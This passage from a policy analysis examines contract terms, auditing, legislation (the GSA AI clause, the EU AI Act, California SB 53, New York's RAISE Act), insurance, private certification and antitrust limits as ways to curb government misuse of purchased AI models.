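Advance notice eases the fear of a sudden stop, but it weakens deterrence. Suppose a two-year contract requires six months' notice before suspension. An agency caught on the first day keeps a quarter of its ordinary use, worth 2.5, and loses only 7.5. The chance of detection then has to exceed about 0.53 to deter it, instead of 0.4. Notice also gives the agency time to move its data, as Unit 8200 reportedly did. The delay may be acceptable for a surveillance programme that takes years to build, but suspension would come too late to stop a cyberattack that takes an afternoon.

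Notifying the buyer of changes to the model is much easier to justify. Like the version controls mentioned earlier, it requires very little of the provider, and on a closed network the buyer can keep the old version anyway.

Auditors with security clearances could read a sample of the agency's requests and tell the provider only whether they found a forbidden use. The contract would have to let them report a violation, because a clearance alone doesn't give them that right. Under Nimbus, according to The Intercept, Google was to set up a team of Israeli employees with clearances to receive government information that they could not share with Google. Such a team may help the customer, but it cannot warn the company about misuse. The contract should also say what happens if the government withdraws the auditors' clearances.

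A provider may also be able to approve uses one at a time. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help with rescuing hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. So a government in a crisis will sometimes accept a supplier's judgement about particular uses. But this help was limited and lasted only a few weeks, and the Pentagon objected strongly to any similar permanent arrangement.

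The buyer's own inspector could hold the logs instead, which would keep the secrets inside the government. An inspector can also ask an analyst why he wanted a list of somebody's contacts, which no detector can do. Part of the software for this already exists. The version of Claude on the Pentagon's network gave each prompt a risk score that Anthropic could not see, and an inspector general could receive those scores.

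The provider would still want some assurance that nobody had altered the logs. The agency could send it a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log. This short code reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it no longer matches the log if someone later changes or deletes an entry. The provider could not use it to detect requests that the agency never logged.

For a closed network, an inspector is probably the most practical of these answers, but it has two large weaknesses. An inspector who checks only for illegal conduct will pass a lawful search that the provider considers illegitimate, unless the contract also requires checking against the provider's limits. The inspector must also be able to report unwelcome findings without being fired. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

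## Which contract terms and laws reduce the hazard?

An inspector can only check an agency's searches against a limit that somebody has set, and finding a breach achieves little if it has no consequences. Four questions therefore help to judge any contract term or law meant to reduce the hazard: who sets the limit, who can see a breach, who pays for the harm, and what happens after a breach.

### The GSA clause

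The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which much of the US government buys commercial technology. Its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies" and overrode any conflicting supplier terms.

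The draft also included an "eyes off" rule, which barred a provider's staff from reading government data except when necessary to deliver the service or respond to an incident. The government could see a log of every time they read it. Under this rule, a provider could hardly have read requests just to check for forbidden uses.

GSA's wish for such terms was understandable, because federal offices buy many products with models inside them and officials cannot study every developer's use policy before using a model. But the ban on refusals was awkward in practice. The draft said that it did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a supplier would apparently have had to switch off its filters while leaving trained refusals in place. A contractor reselling another company's model was worse off, because the draft made the contractor responsible for that company's compliance.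 Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes the override of supplier terms as a reversal of GSA's decade-long effort to accommodate commercial software terms.

The clause's last paragraph let an agency and a supplier revise several parts of the clause, including the licence, in an individual order. A leading AI company might have negotiated a narrower licence that way, but a small reseller probably could not have.

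GSA (2026) published a revised draft on 17 June. It dropped both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The new licence, quoted by Venable (2026), was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, and covered only the commercially available features needed for that work.

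This reverses the default for unlisted uses. Under the March draft, an agency that bought a model to summarise contracts could have used it to search the population's tax and travel records without going back to the supplier. The June wording requires an order that covers the search. But the agency largely writes the description of the work, and "analytical support for the agency's mission" might cover both the summaries and the search.

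The final clause very probably kept the limit to contracted work. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes what changed after June and mentions no return of the broad licence. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that had criticised the earlier text, calling the final version a significant improvement. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which departs from the agency's normal regulations and stands until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

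### What happens if an agency exceeds the contract

The final clause contains more remedies against the supplier than against the agency. A supplier must report its own material violations within 72 hours and disclose any change that materially weakens the model's guardrails within seven days. Will reports that the government may suspend its use of the model "at any time", and that if it ends an order because of the supplier's failings, the supplier owes up to 25 per cent of the order's value towards the cost of removing the model. None of this money goes to third parties harmed by the model's use.

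If a supplier thinks an agency has gone beyond the contracted work, standard federal terms have long required it to keep performing while it pursues a claim. This protects the government from hold-up, since no company can cut off a tax office in the middle of a dispute. But like the reported Nimbus terms, the requirement weakens the threat of termination, because the agency keeps most of its ordinary use even after the supplier catches it going beyond the contract.

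Misuse would be hard to catch in any case. The final clause lets support and security companies handle government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. It also defines "government usage context" as records that show how an agency works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities. This definition follows a test that the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman proposed for deciding which data the government should protect. An agency's questions can reveal its secrets, but providers detect misuse by looking for patterns in those same questions.

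The clause overrides a use policy only where the two conflict. A ban on mass surveillance could therefore still apply to an order for summarising contracts, where it would not hinder the agency. A government lawyer would have more reason to argue that the ban conflicts with the work if the order were for intelligence analysis.

The government could also still apply some political pressure, because it can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. An official might call a refusal to profile protesters ideological. But GSA narrowed this part considerably, and a buyer has good reason to test whether a model slants its answers.

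### Does the clause bind the Pentagon?

The GSA clause does not govern the Pentagon's own AI contracts. According to Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts that many agencies order from, such as the Federal Supply Schedule. The clause can apply if the Pentagon orders through one of them. But OpenAI and Google made their classified agreements directly with the Pentagon, and Hegseth's memorandum requires "any lawful use" language in such contracts.

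The narrower licence may still matter for domestic surveillance, because civilian agencies hold tax, immigration and benefit records on nearly everyone in the country. It also lets these agencies buy from a provider that the Pentagon has excluded. Wilkinson (2026) reported on 27 October, in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, a deal giving federal agencies 40 per cent off their usage of Claude.

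### Limits set by Congress

A statute can bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it uses, so it matters much less that suppliers can be replaced. Congress once ended a public programme much like the search in the earlier example. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency began Total Information Awareness, a project to look for terrorists in travel, financial and other records. In 2003 Congress restricted its use against Americans and then cut off its funding. Reporters later found that parts of the work had moved to the National Security Agency under other names and a classified budget, which made them much harder for outsiders to check.

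Congress has also come close to regulating purchased data. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not pass it. The Biden administration objected that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data, leaving American agencies with less information than their adversaries. That disadvantage is real, but a legislature could reduce it with a narrow exception for emergencies. It could also require agencies to report each use of the exception, which would show whether they were abusing it.

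Congress has so far mainly passed reporting requirements on autonomous weapons. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. These requirements help Congress see what the Pentagon is doing, but they do not prohibit any weapons.

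The law on interrogation offers a stronger model. President Obama had issued an executive order confining all US interrogators to the techniques in an Army field manual, but a successor could have revoked it. In 2015 Congress put the limit into statute. It could similarly require the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 by law, and let the defence secretary waive them only with prompt notice to the armed services committees. Commanders may object that nobody can foresee every emergency, but the waiver would address that concern without leaving the whole rule to the Pentagon.

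The annual defence authorization bill is the obvious place for such limits. The rules on autonomous weapons that a Senate panel approved in 2026 do not bind anyone until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. Presidents signed the previous three bills in the second half of December, and negotiators often drop or weaken a provision that only one chamber wants. A provider deciding in early December what to sign could not safely rely on any limit still under negotiation.

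Legislators could also add a short amendment to the 2018 supply chain law stating that openly negotiated limits on use are not, by themselves, a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy from Anthropic, and could still exclude a supplier if it had evidence that the supplier had tampered with a product. But a provider considering refusal would no longer face the extra penalty that raised the threshold for refusing from 0.5 to 1 in the earlier example. The government would object, as it did in court, that even disclosed restrictions can endanger an operation, but it could still test the model or choose another product.

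A statutory limit still needs a penalty for violations. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 makes some illegal wiretapping a crime and lets certain victims claim damages without proving a financial loss. A law on AI surveillance with the same remedies would help people like the pilot who could not recover damages for mental distress under the Privacy Act, but only if they learned of the surveillance.

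### Duties on providers in Europe and the states

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models directly. Article 53 requires them to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54 makes providers outside the EU appoint a representative there. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

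Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act do little about misuse by a customer. Article 55 does more, because it covers systemic risks, and some of those come from what customers do. The Act's code of practice lists chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks providers should assess. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

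But the Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A provider that sells the same model to hospitals and armies still has duties under Article 55 for that model, but the Act does not control what the army does with its system. Critics understandably see a large gap, since these buyers are the hardest for providers to monitor. The usual reply is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. This explains the gap, but the gap remains in any country whose own laws do not cover these uses.

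California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes it riskier for a provider to make a promise it doesn't enforce. The law mainly covers catastrophes, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It expressly excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it does not require a provider to plan for an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon uses lawfully, even if the weapon might kill hundreds.

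New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a similar Illinois law that also requires independent annual audits from 2028. An auditor could find that a provider had promised to investigate dangerous users and then ignored its own alerts, but no state auditor can check what happened on a classified network.

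| Law | Main duty on the provider | Misuse by customers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | Barely covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Covered if the harm could be large-scale |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Catastrophic misuse only, excluding lawful federal activity |
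| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | Mainly catastrophic misuse |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Mainly catastrophic misuse |

Both California and New York can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Bad publicity, or the risk of having a false statement used against it in a lawsuit, may deter the company more. These laws reduce the provider's moral hazard much more than the buyer's, and they do almost nothing about uses that are illegitimate but not catastrophic. For example, none of them would require a report if a buyer used the model to compile a secret dossier on one judge.

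### Government control over releases

Since June 2026 the US government has also influenced which models anyone can buy. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system.

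Such control could prevent some catastrophic misuse. Officials can test a model using classified weapons knowledge that a company's staff do not have, and can delay the release of a dangerous capability to millions of anonymous customers. However, the review does not reveal how customers use the model once it is on sale, and it provides no compensation for victims.

It also lets the executive branch both buy from the provider and delay its releases. A company negotiating surveillance terms with one department knows that another can delay its next product, even if no official makes a threat. The best argument for this power is that someone has to be able to stop a dangerous release, and a competing company or a court would often be too slow. Published criteria and a right to appeal would preserve most of that benefit while making it harder for officials to use delays as leverage. In early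 November, however, the administration refused to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

### End-use certificates and inspections

Before approving an arms export, governments often require an end-use certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the weapons and for what, and promises not to pass them on without permission. Some governments also send inspectors after the sale.

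An end-user certificate alone is easy to violate. Switzerland sold hand grenades to the United Arab Emirates in 2003. The Emirates gave some to Jordan, and grenades from the sale turned up in Syria in 2012. Switzerland then began to demand the right to inspect weapons after delivery.

Inspections are also harder during a war. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about 59 per cent, by value, of the specially tracked equipment the United States had sent to Ukraine. The Pentagon's records could not yet account for this equipment properly, but that did not show that anyone had stolen or misused it.

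Finding out how a buyer used a weapon is even harder. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined American military support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during the war in Yemen. It found that the State Department could not show that it had investigated any reports of possible unauthorised use. An inspector who counts missiles learns how many are missing, but may not learn why the buyer fired them. The problem is worse with an installed model, because a forbidden search leaves nothing missing for an inspector to count.

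Checks seem to work better when refusing them brings penalties. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government blocked a check on a company for 60 days, the department could add the company to a list that makes American exports harder to obtain. After another 60 days, the company could face much stricter controls. In August 2023 the department removed 27 Chinese entities from the first list after successful checks.

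For AI, a certificate could name the databases a model will search, the office that will use it and the official who approves any change. An inspector could then compare the certificate with the logs. This is most practical when a company sells to a foreign buyer and the company's own government wants the inspection. It is much less practical when the company sells to its own government, because a company has no power to inspect its own defence ministry.

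The certificate could instead go to people who do have that power, such as a legislative committee with security clearances. Even if no one inspects, an official who signs a specific statement has more reason to ask questions before allowing a different use. The benefit is modest and depends on the committee reading the statement, but a buyer can accept this arrangement without giving the provider any control over operations.

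### Compulsory insurance

Nuclear power shows how compulsory insurance can work when a disaster would bankrupt the company responsible. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large US reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives each company some reason to care about safety at the others' plants.

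A similar scheme for AI would require the largest providers to cover damage from catastrophic misuse. Suppose a law makes the provider in the earlier example liable for 70 of the 100 in harm, so its expected liability is 7. An insurer that understands the risk charges at least 7 to cover an unrestricted sale. The provider receives only 5 for that sale, so it stops selling unrestricted access. If the provider can prove that its restrictions work, the premium falls and it can sell restricted access for 3.

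The main objection to relying on insurance is that nobody has good data on AI catastrophes, so insurers may charge far too much or far too little, or refuse cover. The nuclear scheme is a partial answer, because it was set up without a long record of accidents. Companies can share losses through a common fund, and the government can cap what they pay. But a cap leaves the largest losses to victims or taxpayers, and it weakens companies' incentive to take care where the danger is greatest.

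Insurance has two further problems when the buyer is a government. On a closed network, the insurer can see no more than the provider can, so it could not charge a dishonest ministry more than an honest one. Insurance also pays only where the law makes someone liable. A lawful search of everyone's records may create no liability, in which case cover for it would be cheap and the premium would deter nobody. Compulsory insurance could therefore help with catastrophic accidents and crimes, but it would do little to prevent lawful uses that a provider considers illegitimate.

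### Ball's exchange of protection for oversight

Dean Ball, who shared the Pentagon's worry about private control, suggests in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government should authorise private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

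The proposal would let specialists write the standards and revise them faster than a legislature could. A private body might require a developer to investigate suspicious accounts, keep logs and show that it acts on warnings. These duties would make it harder for a developer to rely on a use policy it never enforces. The body could inspect confidential material without publishing it, so the developer would have less reason to avoid learning about a danger.

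But the protection removes one of the developer's reasons to be careful. The provider in the earlier example sells enforceable restricted access once its share *s* of the harm exceeds 0.2. If legal protection lowers *s* from 0.3 to 0.1, the provider prefers to sell unrestricted access. The exchange therefore benefits potential victims only if the private standards prevent more harm than the lawsuits would have.

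Developers would also choose their overseer, which gives overseers a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold risky securities paid for the ratings. Ball answers that the government can withdraw a careless overseer's authority, with consequences for the developers that rely on it. This could work if officials notice the carelessness early, but if they notice only after a disaster, the protection may already have prevented the victims from suing.

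The offer would be worth most to a provider with millions of anonymous customers, since it faces many possible claims and knows little about each user. The offer would have less effect in a sale to the Pentagon. The government's immunity and secrecy already make many lawsuits hopeless, so the provider would gain little extra protection by accepting oversight. A private overseer would also need the Pentagon's permission to see how the military used the model.

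A legislature could improve the exchange by making the protection conditional. For example, a provider that did nothing after a credible warning about a customer might lose the protection for that customer. This would bring back some of the litigation Ball wants to avoid, but mainly for providers that had a chance to stop the misuse.

### Limits that providers agree on

Most customers who buy made-to-order DNA use it for ordinary research, but a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check both the sequences and the customers.

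The arrangement makes it easier for a member to turn away a suspicious order, because another member is less likely to fill it. But it does not stop every such order. In a test that the FBI approved, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The researchers had split the material across orders, much as a forbidden AI project can be split into tasks that look harmless one at a time. Suppliers later improved their screening software, but the arrangement still depends on how well each member checks its orders.

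If AI providers agreed not to sell on unrestricted terms, the people in the agency's records could benefit greatly. In the earlier example, one refusal prevented 2.8 of the expected harm of 10, and refusals by every capable rival prevented all of it. An agreement would also reassure a provider that is willing to refuse only if the others do.

American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to jointly refuse to sell to a buyer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some joint refusals to deal as illegal without asking whether they had good effects. In 1990 the Supreme Court considered a boycott by a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held that the boycott was plainly illegal, even though better pay might have improved the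 defence of their poor clients.

The lawyers wanted more money for themselves, whereas AI providers could say that they wanted only to prevent surveillance. They could also cite a 1982 decision that protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. But those boycotters were mostly customers seeking equal rights, while the AI companies would be competitors withholding a product from a buyer. Courts are also wary of claims that restricting competition serves the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding made buildings safer.

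A narrow agreement among providers might survive an antitrust challenge. If they adopted a common test for whether a model can safely control a weapon, and each then decided for itself what to sell, a court would probably weigh the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. A shared promise never to sell to the Pentagon without two specific restrictions would be much riskier. Providers could ask the Justice Department for its view in advance, though it belongs to the same executive branch as the Pentagon.

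Competitors can also lobby the government together, which the law generally protects. Companies, trade groups and civil liberties organisations all commented on the GSA clause, and its broad licence disappeared without any company having to refuse a sale. A provider can also publish its limits and hope that others independently copy them. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the court's decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, so some may hesitate to publish their limits.

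The democratic objection, that companies acting together could remove a lawful option without a vote, is harder to answer than the legal one. Congress could authorise providers to agree on limits for named uses for a few years, so that elected officials choose the limits and can let them expire. The Defense Production Act already offers a legal defence to companies that join certain voluntary agreements for national defence, but the executive branch has to sponsor them. An administration that wants unrestricted terms is unlikely to sponsor an agreement to restrict use, so providers would probably need a new statute.
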